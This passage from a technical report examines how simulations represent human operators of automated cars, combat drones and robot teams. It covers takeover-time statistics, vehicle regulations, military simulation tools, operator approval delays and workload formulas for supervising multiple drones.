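Researchers study both situations mostly in driving simulators. A participant sits in a simulated car that drives itself, often while reading or using a tablet. Then something goes wrong, such as a crashed car blocking the lane. The system usually issues a takeover request, a light, sound or vibration that signals the driver to take control. The takeover time runs from the request, or from the event if there is no request, until the driver intervenes. In many experiments, the driver counts as having intervened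 after turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10% of the way down. Researchers may also record when the driver's eyes return to the road and hands reach the wheel. To judge the quality of control, they look at how sharply the driver brakes or swerves and how close the car comes to a collision.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. To see what causes the differences, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments:

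| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the collision or other limit | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Getting a takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Getting a request by sound instead of by light alone (few studies) | −1.41 s |

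Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so takeover time reflects choice as well as ability. With time to spare, they check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. Choice may explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although older people have slower simple reactions. Older drivers may take over promptly out of caution even when there is no hurry.

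The effect of traffic on takeover time is less settled. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, surrounding traffic lengthened takeovers by about half a second, perhaps because drivers had more to check. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, instead links heavier traffic with shorter takeover times. A modeller could therefore find support for making simulated drivers take over either more slowly or more quickly in traffic.

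### Why the average is a poor safety limit

Drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to take over, so a carmaker that allowed only that long would leave slower drivers too little time. Reaction times cluster at the short end, with a long tail of slow responses, and the size of this tail matters more for safety than the average. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was 1.123 times the median in 14 studies that reported both.

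This ratio gives a rough estimate of the tail. If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for data of this shape, the mean divided by the median equals exp(σ²/2), where σ is the spread of the logarithms of the times. A ratio of 1.123 gives a σ of about 0.48. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, about 40% of drivers would exceed the carmaker's limit. One in 20 would need more than 5.3 seconds, one in 100 more than 7.4, and one in 1,000 more than 10.7. The real tail is probably worse, because a driver who has fallen asleep differs from an alert one in more than reaction speed.

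Published averages also tend to leave out the worst cases. If one of 20 participants hits the obstacle without reacting, there is no takeover time to record, and the average describes the other 19. A fast takeover isn't necessarily safe either. Several experiments found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues say their results are unsuitable for estimating crash likelihood or setting a general safe time limit.

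In the Tempe crash, the operator needed to be braking fully within about 2.7 seconds of leaving the curve. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would only just have been touching the controls by then. The average in the most urgent scenarios was 2.25 seconds, which would have left less than half a second to reach full braking.

A better operator model would derive a range of takeover times from the situation instead of assuming a fixed one. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of experiments and driver models, considers evidence accumulation a promising way to do this. The simulated driver accumulates signs of danger, such as an obstacle growing larger in view, and acts when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 10 units and evidence arrives at 5 units a second, the driver acts after two seconds; at 2 units a second, the driver acts after five.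 A driver who is looking down collects no visual evidence from the road. Such a model could represent the last six seconds in Tempe much better than a fixed delay, but the modeller would still have to specify how often an operator looks down after nine months in the job.

### Simulator drivers and real ones

Expecting an emergency may make drivers in a simulator take over faster, while the lack of danger may slow them down because they have less reason to hurry. The pooled results give a rough idea of the effect of expectation, with drivers taking over about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request and a full second faster on their second takeover. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were probably not the participant's first. The effect of danger is harder to measure, because researchers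 can't ethically expose people to a serious risk of a crash.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The average takeover time was 2.67 seconds in basic desktop simulators, 2.84 in mid-range ones and 2.57 in the most realistic group. The type of simulator made no significant difference once Zhang and colleagues had allowed for other factors. This supports using cheaper simulators, but it is weak evidence about takeover times on the road, because the most realistic group combined the five real-car studies with 40 that used simulators on moving platforms.

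Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect may carry over to real driving even if the number of seconds does not. This seems a sensible way to use the results, which are decent evidence that holding a phone slows a takeover but only weakly support any particular number of seconds as enough.

Short experiments also miss the effects of months of routine work. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe and had cameras in its cars. Analysing the footage would have cost very little extra and could have shown how attention changes among people doing the real job.

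### What the car does if nobody responds

Regulators can make the driver's response time matter less by requiring the car to cope when the driver doesn't respond. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping systems. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* that such a system performs the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022) raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

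When the driver must take back control, the system issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. The car must immediately suspend any built-in display that the driver is using for something other than driving, as UNECE explains in an earlier version of the regulation. If the driver does not respond appropriately, the system must be able to stop the car, according to the copy of the regulation on Lexploria, a legal research site.

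The car's ability to stop itself is a more important safeguard than the warning it gives the driver. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres a second, so a driver who needs 5.3 seconds to take over travels about 190 metres before doing so. No warning of a fixed length can be long enough for a driver who is asleep or ill. A car that can stop itself can do so even if the driver does not respond, although a stationary car on a motorway is also dangerous.

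But the system can issue a transition demand only if it detects that the driver needs to take over. Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a transition demand to help much. The rule on displays has a gap too, because it covers the car's own screens but not a handheld phone, the distraction that slowed takeovers most in the pooled experiments. Regulation 157 leaves rules on drivers' behaviour to individual countries.

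### The rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) identifies it as UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July. The regulation will take effect on its specified date for every party that has not objected or opted out.

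The new regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026). A manufacturer whose system hands control to a person would presumably have to justify its assumptions about that person in the safety case. This could stop manufacturers relying on an untested human response, as Boeing did with its pilots, but a weak assumption could get through if the assessor does not challenge it.

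The regulation does address what users are doing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137* (2026) describes a correction to a clause about gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. Checking gaze is useful, and in Tempe it would have revealed the problem long before the crash. But gaze is only a partial measure of attention, since a person can look at the road while thinking about something else.

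A companion global regulation has many of the same requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) would require manufacturers to document what each of their simulation tools covers and its limits. A manufacturer that relied on a simulation like Volvo's would then have to state that the simulation did not model a driver's response. The effect of these requirements will depend largely on how authorities interpret them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance that was still in draft, with a revised version due in September 2026. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

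A car with nobody in the driver's seat may still have a remote human supervisor. When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state required only that someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. A remote supervisor sees the road through cameras, cannot feel the car brake, and may be responsible for several vehicles. The pooled takeover times come from people already sitting behind the wheel of one car, so they are a poor basis for modelling remote supervision.

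## Combat simulations: the operator as a rule or a fixed delay

Armed forces also want one person to supervise several vehicles from a distance. They often test the idea in constructive simulations, in which software simulates both the people and the machines. A common US tool is AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling. DSIAC (2023), a US defence information centre, describes it as a government-owned framework that the Department of Defense uses mainly for buying equipment, analysing operations and research. Users build their own scenarios and can add code.

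### How a simulated battle runs

An AFSIM scenario contains entities such as drones, trucks and radar sites. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's handout *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022), each entity has modular components, including sensors, weapons and "movers" that determine how it travels. A script controls what the entity does.

In a discrete-event simulation, the clock jumps from one event to the next instead of ticking steadily. Suppose that 100 seconds into a battle, a drone's radar detects a missile 12 km away, approaching at 1 km per second. The software then does roughly the following:

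1. It calculates that the missile will arrive at 112 seconds and puts that event on a list.
2. It adds the missile to the drone's own picture of the battle.
3. It checks the drone's script against that picture and finds a rule that calls for a sharp turn.
4. It puts the turn on the list, at whatever time the script specifies.
5. It moves the clock to the earliest event on the list and deals with that one.

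If nothing happens between 101 and 108 seconds, the simulation skips that interval, so an hour-long battle may take only seconds to run.

The drone's picture of the battle can be wrong, because AFSIM's entities act on what they perceive, not on the true state of the battle. Brawler, an air-combat simulation that the US military also uses, works similarly. *The Method and Application of Aircrew Proficiency to High-Fidelity Mission Models* (Emanuel, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) explains that each simulated aircrew in Brawler has a "mental model" of the battle, which can be out of date, incomplete or corrupted. A scripted crew then draws the prescribed conclusion from whatever picture it has, so it may fail to evade a missile that its radar missed, but it will not hesitate after seeing one on the screen.

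The human decision comes at step 3. Modellers often code it as a finite-state machine, in which the simulated person is always in one of a few states and moves to another when certain conditions hold. In *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2021), a simulated fighter pilot has four states: patrol, commit to an attack, abort it, or break away from a missile. When the aircraft's sensors detect an incoming missile, the pilot switches to "break".

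A state machine changes state as soon as the condition holds, so a simulated pilot decides instantly unless the modeller adds a delay. The simplest option is a fixed delay. For example, the simulation could schedule every turn for eight seconds after the detection.

*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a dissertation on combat simulation, points out two advantages of rules. Anyone who understands them can see why a simulated soldier did something, and each rule captures a separate piece of expert knowledge. But rules become hard to manage as their number grows, and they work badly in situations that nobody anticipated. Choate's *Extending AFSIM with Behavioral Emergence* describes the burden on designers, who must write instructions for every combination of circumstances that an entity may meet (1,024 combinations for ten yes-or-no conditions).

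As early as 1998, the National Academies' *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* argued that a script for each soldier cannot reproduce how soldiers react to what they see and hear in contact with the enemy. Developers have since added more flexible methods. *Unified behavior framework in discrete event simulation systems* (2017) describes software that lets AFSIM users combine several ways of making decisions instead of choosing one. This gives simulated people a wider range of behaviour but does not necessarily make them behave more like humans.

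### Detailed machines, simple operators

Wang and Kosowski (2019) reviewed this problem for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group in *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations*. They focused on supervised systems, which software controls directly while a person gives occasional instructions and steps in when necessary. They concluded that existing combat simulations represent autonomous systems in high fidelity but represent their operators poorly. In their view, even the systems are represented in high fidelity only in physical matters such as movement, sensing, targeting and survivability.

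Experiments with people in simulators identified five human attributes that affect how well a supervised system performs: trust, the value that an operator adds by intervening, workload, the division of attention (with the situation awareness that depends on it), and learning. Motivated operators improved results by intervening, especially when the machine met something it had not been programmed for, such as a new mission or a change in the weather. But each intervention also takes up the operator's time, so the value of intervening can conflict with workload.

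They propose borrowing from two other kinds of simulation whose builders have already represented these attributes. One is a discrete-event model of the operator, in which tasks arrive and wait while the operator is busy. The other is system dynamics, which represents a situation as loops of cause and effect. For example, if a drone performs badly, the operator trusts it less and intervenes more, which raises their workload. If the operator is already overloaded, the drone then performs even worse, and trust falls again. If the operator has time to spare, the interventions help, the drone performs better and trust recovers. A script with a fixed delay can't represent either loop, because nothing that happens in the battle changes the operator.

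Wang and Kosowski offer these models as lessons for combat modellers, but applying them would take further work. A system dynamics model might produce a trust level of 0.6, while a combat simulation needs a yes or no on whether the operator approves this turn at this moment. Someone has to write a rule that converts the trust level into that answer, and then check the rule against people's actual decisions.

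Six years later the gap was still open. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature. It lists several reasons:

- Developers often build autonomous systems without robust logic for sharing authority and responsibility with people.
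- Nobody has a history of operating such systems in battle, so it is hard to work out in advance how crews will use them.
- Current measures rely on single-use test cases that do not account for people and machines working as partners.
- Traditional measures such as reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters in a complex setting.
- An operator's mental load can change dramatically when several systems work together.
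- Test teams often cannot see clearly what the machine is doing or what its priorities are.

The guidebook's advice on simulation shows the same imbalance. It lists eight types of model and simulation for test engineers. It defines "cognitive models" as abstract representations of the autonomy under test, and "cognitive simulations" reproduce the machine's "thought process". System models cover the vehicle and its sensors, and environmental models cover the world around it. Two more types differ only in whether they run at normal speed or faster. People appear only in the definitions of the last two, virtual and constructive simulation. The list has no separate entry for a model of the operator, so it gives no guidance on how the simulated people should behave.

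The Department of Defense names two tools for modelling human work: IMPRINT, which calculates workload, and the Infantry Warrior Simulation (IWARS). It lists AFSIM separately, as a general resource for simulating autonomous systems. It also recommends simulations that include human operators alongside several autonomous systems, and asks for tests that assess people and machines together during a whole mission. These aims are sensible, but a tester who follows them will still have to find or build the operator model.

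Some newer work on testing explicitly leaves out the person. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) lay out a path from simulation to orbit for software that reasons and acts, but leave testing collaboration and interaction to future work.

### What a fixed delay hides

A hypothetical extension of the missile example shows how much a simple model of the operator can distort a result. The drone's software proposes an evasive turn, but a remote operator has to approve it. If the operator does so within 12 seconds, the drone survives. Otherwise, the missile hits it.

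Suppose operators take eight seconds on average to respond, and a modeller gives the simulated operator a fixed eight-second delay. The drone then survives every run if the time limit is longer than eight seconds and is lost in every run if it is shorter, so the simulation can only produce failure rates of 0% or 100%.

Real response times vary. Suppose they follow a log-normal distribution with a median of eight seconds, and that the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 0.5, close to the 0.48 estimated earlier for drivers taking over a car. The probability of a late approval is then

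P(T > 12) = 1 − Φ(ln(12/8) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(0.81) ≈ 0.21,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The missile hits about 21% of the drones. Using the mean instead of the median would not have warned the modeller, because the mean is 9.1 seconds, still comfortably inside the limit. To get late approvals down to 1% with the same spread, designers would have to cut the median to about 3.7 seconds or give the operator almost 26 seconds to decide.

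Now suppose that some of the software's proposals are wrong. In those cases, it has mistaken something harmless for a missile, and the turn it proposes would put the drone in the path of another aircraft. The drone is lost only if the operator approves the turn within 12 seconds. The table shows how many drones five simulated operators would lose in 1,000 such decisions, assuming that none of them rejects a correct proposal.

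| Simulated operator | Drones lost if 50 proposals are wrong | Drones lost if 300 proposals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes 8 s, rejects every wrong proposal | 0 | 0 |
| Median 8 s, rejects every wrong proposal | 198 | 146 |
| Median 8 s, approves 40% of wrong proposals | 214 | 241 |
| Careful: median 10 s, approves 10% of wrong proposals | 343 | 270 |
| Hasty: median 4 s, approves everything | 63 | 306 |

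The hasty operator loses the fewest drones of the four operators whose response times vary when the software is right 95% of the time, but the most of all five when it is right only 70% of the time. The careful and hasty operators lose equally many when about 27% of proposals are wrong. From the 95% result alone, an analyst might reasonably conclude that the approval step does more harm than good. Modelling the operator as a fixed delay would hide these differences between operators and how they depend on the software's accuracy.

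Losses also depend on the rule for approval. Wang and Kosowski distinguish management by consent, where the machine waits for approval, from management by exception, where it goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. If the operator in the third row worked by exception, the drone would make every correct turn, and losses would fall from 214 to about 26 in the first column and from 241 to about 158 in the second. This assumes that the operator checks proposals equally carefully under either rule, but Wang and Kosowski warn that management by exception can lead operators who trust the machine too much to stop checking. An operator who never objected would lose 50 drones in the first column and 300 in the second.

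### Simulated pilots who make mistakes

The US Navy has funded a more realistic model of the operator, but it represents fighter pilots, not people supervising drones. Emanuel and colleagues describe how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built it in a system called the Proficiency-Enabled Mission Model. They say earlier mission models often assumed that operators were flawless, or that random variation in factors such as detection range and missile flight would also account for human variation. Johns Hopkins APL's *Modeling Warfighter Decision-Making* calls the operator behaviour in earlier models "by the book".

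The human data come from a Navy project that has recorded aircrews' performance in major training exercises before deployment since 2015. The data show whether each missile shot met a checklist of conditions and whether the crew made each defensive manoeuvre early, on time or late, and by how much. Analysts then group crews with similar careers and training.

The simulation decides each shot or defence by a random draw. If a group of crews made 45 valid shots in 60 attempts, a simulated crew from that group makes a valid shot with probability *p* = 0.75. If a simulated crew defends late, the model draws the delay from an exponential distribution with density λe^(−λ*t*), where 1/λ is the average delay observed in training.

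This is a large improvement on a pilot who never errs, but it relies on some strong assumptions. Each error is independent of the last, and *p* stays the same throughout a mission. A simulated pilot who has just seen a wingman shot down is therefore no more likely to make a mistake. The exponential distribution also implies that a crew already six seconds late is just as likely to notice in the next three seconds as it was in the first three. Real crews might become more likely to notice as the missile gets closer, or might have fixed on something else and not notice at all. Emanuel and colleagues say that experts agreed to treat errors as independent, and that they had no time to investigate more complicated versions.

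As a refinement, the model can draw a different *p* for each mission instead of using a single *p* for each group. Suppose a mission succeeds only if the crew gets four actions right in a row. A group with *p* = 0.75 on every mission succeeds 32% of the time. A group with *p* = 1 on half its missions and *p* = 0.5 on the other half has the same average *p* but succeeds 53% of the time. On the missions where *p* = 0.5, it succeeds only 6% of the time, and a commander might want to know about those even if the average looks good.

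The team also made the rules easier to check. The state machines in Brawler can run to hundreds of thousands of lines of FORTRAN code, which few pilots could review. APL built a tool that shows the tactics as boxes and arrows and translates them into code. After an hour of training, combat experts could read the diagrams and comment on them. Their comments are useful evidence that the simulated pilots' tactics are right, and the training data show how often real pilots fail to carry them out.

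To validate their simulations, Emanuel and colleagues propose simulating the training exercises with the same opposing aircraft and the observed error rates, then checking whether the results match what happened in training. Experts also watch replays of simulated battles to look for strange behaviour. Outsiders can't judge how close the match was, because all the results from Brawler are classified and the published charts are mock-ups. The Navy evidently found the work useful, since it informed investment decisions and changes in how strike-fighter crews train.

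Even a good match with training would not show whether the model can predict how crews would perform against modern aircraft. The Navy trains against ageing aircraft that no longer resemble the fighters of its strongest potential opponents, and one purpose of the model is to simulate the same crews against modern ones. But the model's error rates come from exercises against the old aircraft, and crews may well make more mistakes against a faster, less familiar enemy. Analysts can test the effect of a higher error rate, but they have no measurements of how much higher it should be.

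Emanuel and colleagues think others could apply the method wherever there are accepted tactics, ways of measuring how well people follow them, and opportunities to collect data. For operators of autonomous systems, the first condition is the hardest to meet. The Navy could count invalid shots because its fighter school had already defined a valid one. If nobody has established when an operator should overrule a drone, testers can't say which decisions were errors.

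### Connecting real people to the simulation

Another proposal is to include real people in the simulations. The military already links simulations, so that a pilot in a real aircraft, another in a flight simulator and a squadron of simulated aircraft can take part in the same exercise. Holland, Whitaker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation*, argue that these linked exercises should also include teams of people and AI, which current exercises cannot represent well enough.

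Holland and colleagues start from a gap in the usual scheme for classifying simulations. Live, virtual and constructive simulation cover three of the four combinations of real or simulated people and real or simulated equipment. The fourth, simulated people with real equipment, had no agreed name when the scheme appeared in 1991 because there were no examples. An AI system that flies a real aircraft now fits there. Holland and colleagues adopt a revised scheme by Loper and Sitterle (2023) that treats learning AI as a separate participant, either present or absent. It has no category for simulated AI, on the grounds that AI is already software and testers can run the real thing.

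This is a good reason not to simplify the AI, but the operator still has to be simulated. In the revised version of constructive simulation, the actual AI works with simulated people and equipment. The results would then combine the AI's exact behaviour with a guess about the operator's, which is the imbalance that Wang and Kosowski described.

Linked simulations need a shared standard for exchanging data. Holland and colleagues name two that the US military relies on, the High-Level Architecture (HLA) and Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS), along with the TENA framework for joining live, virtual and constructive elements. DIS predefines its messages, and the main ones describe physical facts such as an entity's position, its speed and whether it has fired. HLA is more flexible because participants agree on a shared description of objects and events before the exercise.

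Neither kind of message is enough to reconstruct what happened between the drone and its operator. If the drone fails to turn, the other computers see only that it flew straight on. To tell whether the operator was late, rejected the turn or never saw the proposal, the simulations would also have to exchange:

- the AI's proposal, with its stated confidence and reasons;
- the time at which the proposal appeared on the operator's screen;
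- the operator's answer and the time it came;
- who had authority to act at that moment;
- what other tasks the operator was handling.

The times have to be accurate. If two computers' clocks differ by one second, a 12-second limit can become an 11-second one, which raises the share of late approvals in the earlier example from 21% to 26%.

HLA users could add such information by agreement, while DIS users would need new messages or would have to fit the data into general-purpose ones. Agreeing on what the data mean is harder. Any computer can record an approval as an event, but it cannot record trust or situation awareness that way. If one simulation outputs a trust level of 0.7, another can use it only if both teams measured trust the same way. Holland and colleagues call for shared measures of trust, situation awareness and mission effectiveness, and for technical guidelines on representing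 human-AI teams.

HLA, DIS and TENA all exist, but the human-AI version is a proposal. Holland and colleagues illustrate it with a scenario in which analysts and a swarm of drones search for a terrorist leader until a helicopter crash forces them to split up. The scenario is well chosen because the interruption would test how the team divides its attention, but they describe no trial and report no data. They also list serious obstacles, including the cost of translating between standards, cybersecurity, and the difficulty of validating a simulation with so many parts.

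### Changing one factor at a time

A linked exercise involves so many people and systems that its organisers may struggle to tell what caused a result. A controlled experiment makes this easier. *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks*, Volkova's abstract for a 2026 modelling conference, describes a drone simulation in which two groups of runs differ in exactly one factor. The factor can be a property of the AI, such as its autonomy; a condition, such as fuel or communications; or something about the operator, such as expertise, situation awareness, vigilance or trust. The software then scores each run for ten kinds of risk.

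The simulation has produced first results, with language models playing the members of the drone team. The abstract reports significant effects for three of the 22 combinations of factor and risk. Two involve fuel level, which reduced the risk of missing an anomaly but increased the risk of inadequate supervision. The third is a small effect of communications. Operator expertise also seemed to reduce one of these risks and increase the other, but it is not among the significant results. Volkova concludes that testers should look at each kind of risk separately instead of adding them into one safety score, which is good advice even if later tests don't confirm the individual effects.

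The abstract reports that fuel level reduced the risk of missed anomalies by 160.7%. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure must refer to some other scale, which makes its size hard to interpret. The abstract also reports no comparison with real people. Without one, the experiment can show how changing the setting called "trust" affects the simulation, but not whether that setting behaves like human trust.

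Varying one factor at a time can also mislead when factors interact. In the earlier table, replacing the hasty operator with the one in the third row increases losses by 151 drones when 50 proposals are wrong, but reduces them by 65 when 300 are wrong. Testers who held the AI's accuracy at 95% would conclude that haste reduces losses. They would need to vary the operator and the AI together to find that the effect of haste depends on the AI's accuracy.

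### Using a few people to calibrate many runs

Testing with real people would settle many of these questions, but people can't take part in a simulation that runs faster than real time. If an operator needs eight seconds to decide and the simulation runs at 100 times normal speed, 800 seconds of the battle pass before the decision is made. Running 10,000 half-hour missions with a person would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, compared with 50 hours for a simulated operator at that speed. The Department of Defense points out that the AI can have the same limit, because some decision software runs realistically only at normal speed.

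A practical compromise is to measure a small number of people and use the results to set up the simulated operator. In the drone example, testers might put 40 trained operators in front of a realistic screen, record how long each takes to approve a turn, and fit a distribution to the times. The simulation can then draw any number of approval times from that distribution.

The extra runs do not make up for the small number of people. If 21% of the 40 operators are late, the true share could plausibly be 13 percentage points higher or lower. Running 10,000 simulated decisions adds an error of less than one point but does not reduce that 13-point uncertainty. A report that gave only the simulation's error would therefore greatly overstate the precision of the result. Asking each operator to make ten decisions helps, but less than testing 400 operators once each, because someone who is slow once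 is likely to be slow again.

Simulation can also show which measurements are worth making. In the table, when operators approve 40% of wrong proposals instead of none, drone losses rise by only 16 if the AI is right 95% of the time, but by 95 if it is right 70% of the time. Testers with a reliable AI should therefore use most of their human trials to measure response times. If they expect an enemy to deceive the AI, they should use more of the trials to measure how well operators spot bad advice.

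Testers have to keep some of the human trials for checking the model. If they fit it to 30 operators and it then predicts how the other ten behave, that is better evidence than a close fit to all 40. Predicting behaviour in a different situation, such as the same operators supervising four drones instead of one, is better still because it is much closer to how analysts will use the model.

### What it would take to accredit an operator model

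Before the US military relies on a simulation for an important decision, it normally wants verification and accreditation as well as validation. Verification checks that the software does what its designers intended, and accreditation is the official decision to accept it for a particular purpose. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 covers all three.

A simulation can be accepted without anyone having validated the people in it. According to Emanuel and colleagues, Brawler is accepted for air-combat analysis across the Department of Defense, but the usual analyses assumed perfect crews. An operator model therefore needs its own accreditation, starting with a narrow statement of purpose. The statement needs to be specific enough to test, such as "predicts the share of late approvals by trained operators using this screen with up to four drones" rather than "represents a drone operator".

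The accrediting authority would also have to decide in advance how close a match it will accept. To measure a late-approval rate of about 21% to within five percentage points, testers need roughly 250 independent decisions by real operators, which is feasible. But to show with 95% confidence that operators make a rare error, such as wrongly approving a strike, fewer than once in 1,000 strikes, they would need about 3,000 trials with no wrong approvals. Few programmes could run that many trials with trained people, and the participants would soon realise that they were being tested with wrong advice.

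Expert review can't replace these measurements. An experienced pilot watching a replay can often spot a simulated crew doing something no real crew would do, but can't tell from a few replays whether crews are late 9% of the time or 21%, because the individual decisions are believable at either rate.

An accredited operator model would also go out of date sooner than a model of a missile, because operators keep adapting to their work and to AI updates. The accreditation would have to specify which AI version, screen and training it covers, and which changes require new trials with people.

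## Drone supervision: calculating an operator's workload

Designers would like to know how many drones one person can supervise before they build the drones. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulator experiments in which one person controlled from one to 12 drones, with varying amounts of automation. Researchers have developed two ways of calculating this limit. One counts the seconds of attention that each drone needs. The other scores how hard the operator has to look, listen, think and act at each moment. Unlike a fixed reaction time, both give a simulated operator a limited capacity for work.

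### From seconds of attention to a number of drones

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a drone alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore performance to that level, including the time spent working out what is wrong.

Suppose neglect time is 120 seconds and interaction time is 30 seconds. After attending to one drone, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs attention again. That is enough time for four other drones at 30 seconds each, so the operator can supervise five:

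number of drones = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 120/30 + 1 = 5

Researchers call this number fan-out. Each drone takes up 30 of every 150 seconds, or 20% of the operator's time, so five drones take up 100% and leave no time to rest, answer the radio or deal with a problem that takes longer than usual. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, three drones are manageable (60%) and four are too many (80%).

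Even 70% is more demanding than it sounds. In the simulator experiments that Wang and Kosowski reviewed, an operator counted as busy only while making decisions, such as replanning a route or approving an attack, and not while watching the screens.

A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a designer can increase neglect time by slowing a robot down, because it then takes longer to run into trouble. The operator can supervise more robots, but each one does less. Extra robots are also useless if there isn't enough for them to do. For example, a third robot may add nothing to a search for two targets.

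### Where waiting comes from

The formula assumes that the drones need attention at even intervals. In practice, two will sometimes need it at once, and one has to wait. A standard queueing model gives the effect of these waits, assuming that neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages of 120 and 30 seconds (following exponential distributions) and that a perfectly alert operator deals with one drone at a time.

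| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator is free | Average number of drones performing acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 14 s | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 24 s | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 37 s | 3.2 |

The fifth drone adds less than half a working drone, because all five now wait longer.

Queues are only one source of waiting. Cummings and Mitchell add the time that a drone waits because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs help. They also describe the time a drone waits while the operator works on its problem, but this is already part of interaction time. Their revised formula adds the other two kinds of waiting to interaction time:

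number of drones = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting, the estimate falls from five drones to 120/60 + 1 = 3.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones on missions against enemy air defences. Most were serving officers or officer cadets, and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated drones in service. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and the other with 13. Participants used one of four displays:

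- a table of times and targets;
- a timeline with the same information;
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them;
- a timeline combined with software that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Interaction averaged 81.5 seconds, queueing 35.0 seconds and lost situation awareness 263.7 seconds. Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Participants typically forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area without redirecting it.

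With these waits included, the predicted number of drones fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The 36% fall was for the display with automatic firing, so even a highly automated system left drones waiting for someone to notice them. The display that recommended schedule changes caused particular trouble in the harder session, because participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones that needed immediate help.

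The results for individual displays are tentative because only three people used each one. The software also inferred lost situation awareness from inactivity, so it could count someone who was thinking about a problem as having missed it. The 36% to 67% is the difference between the results of two formulas. The experiment couldn't show how many drones people were able to supervise, because everyone supervised four. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as giving an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

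The revised formula is also circular, because the waiting time it uses to calculate capacity depends on the number of drones. In the queueing example, the average wait in an experiment with three drones would be 14 seconds, which gives a capacity of 3.7. With five drones, the wait would be 37 seconds and the capacity 2.8, even though the operator and the drones are identical. A measurement made with four drones is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with eight.

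### Checking the formula against people

A better test lets the number of machines vary. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), gave each participant 18 simulated robots, more than anyone was likely to manage, and recorded how many were moving on average. The robots had to find ten targets in a maze that was hidden until a robot explored it. In early trials, some paid volunteers made little effort, so the researchers instead had eight people race each other for cash prizes.

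Participants used the same controls for three types of robot. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned a route around those it could detect. In a maze where obstacles covered 35% of the area, participants kept an average of 1.5 simple robots, 2.9 bouncing robots or 5.1 planning robots moving. When obstacles covered 22%, they kept an average of 9.1 planning robots moving.

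Olsen and Wood couldn't observe interaction time directly, because operators spend much of it thinking. Instead, they calculated it by dividing the time a robot stayed active after each command by the number of active robots. If the formula is right, robots with the same controls should give the same interaction time, and they did, within statistical error.

Their interaction figure for the simple robot in each maze can also be used to predict how many of the other robots people would keep moving. The table shows these predictions.

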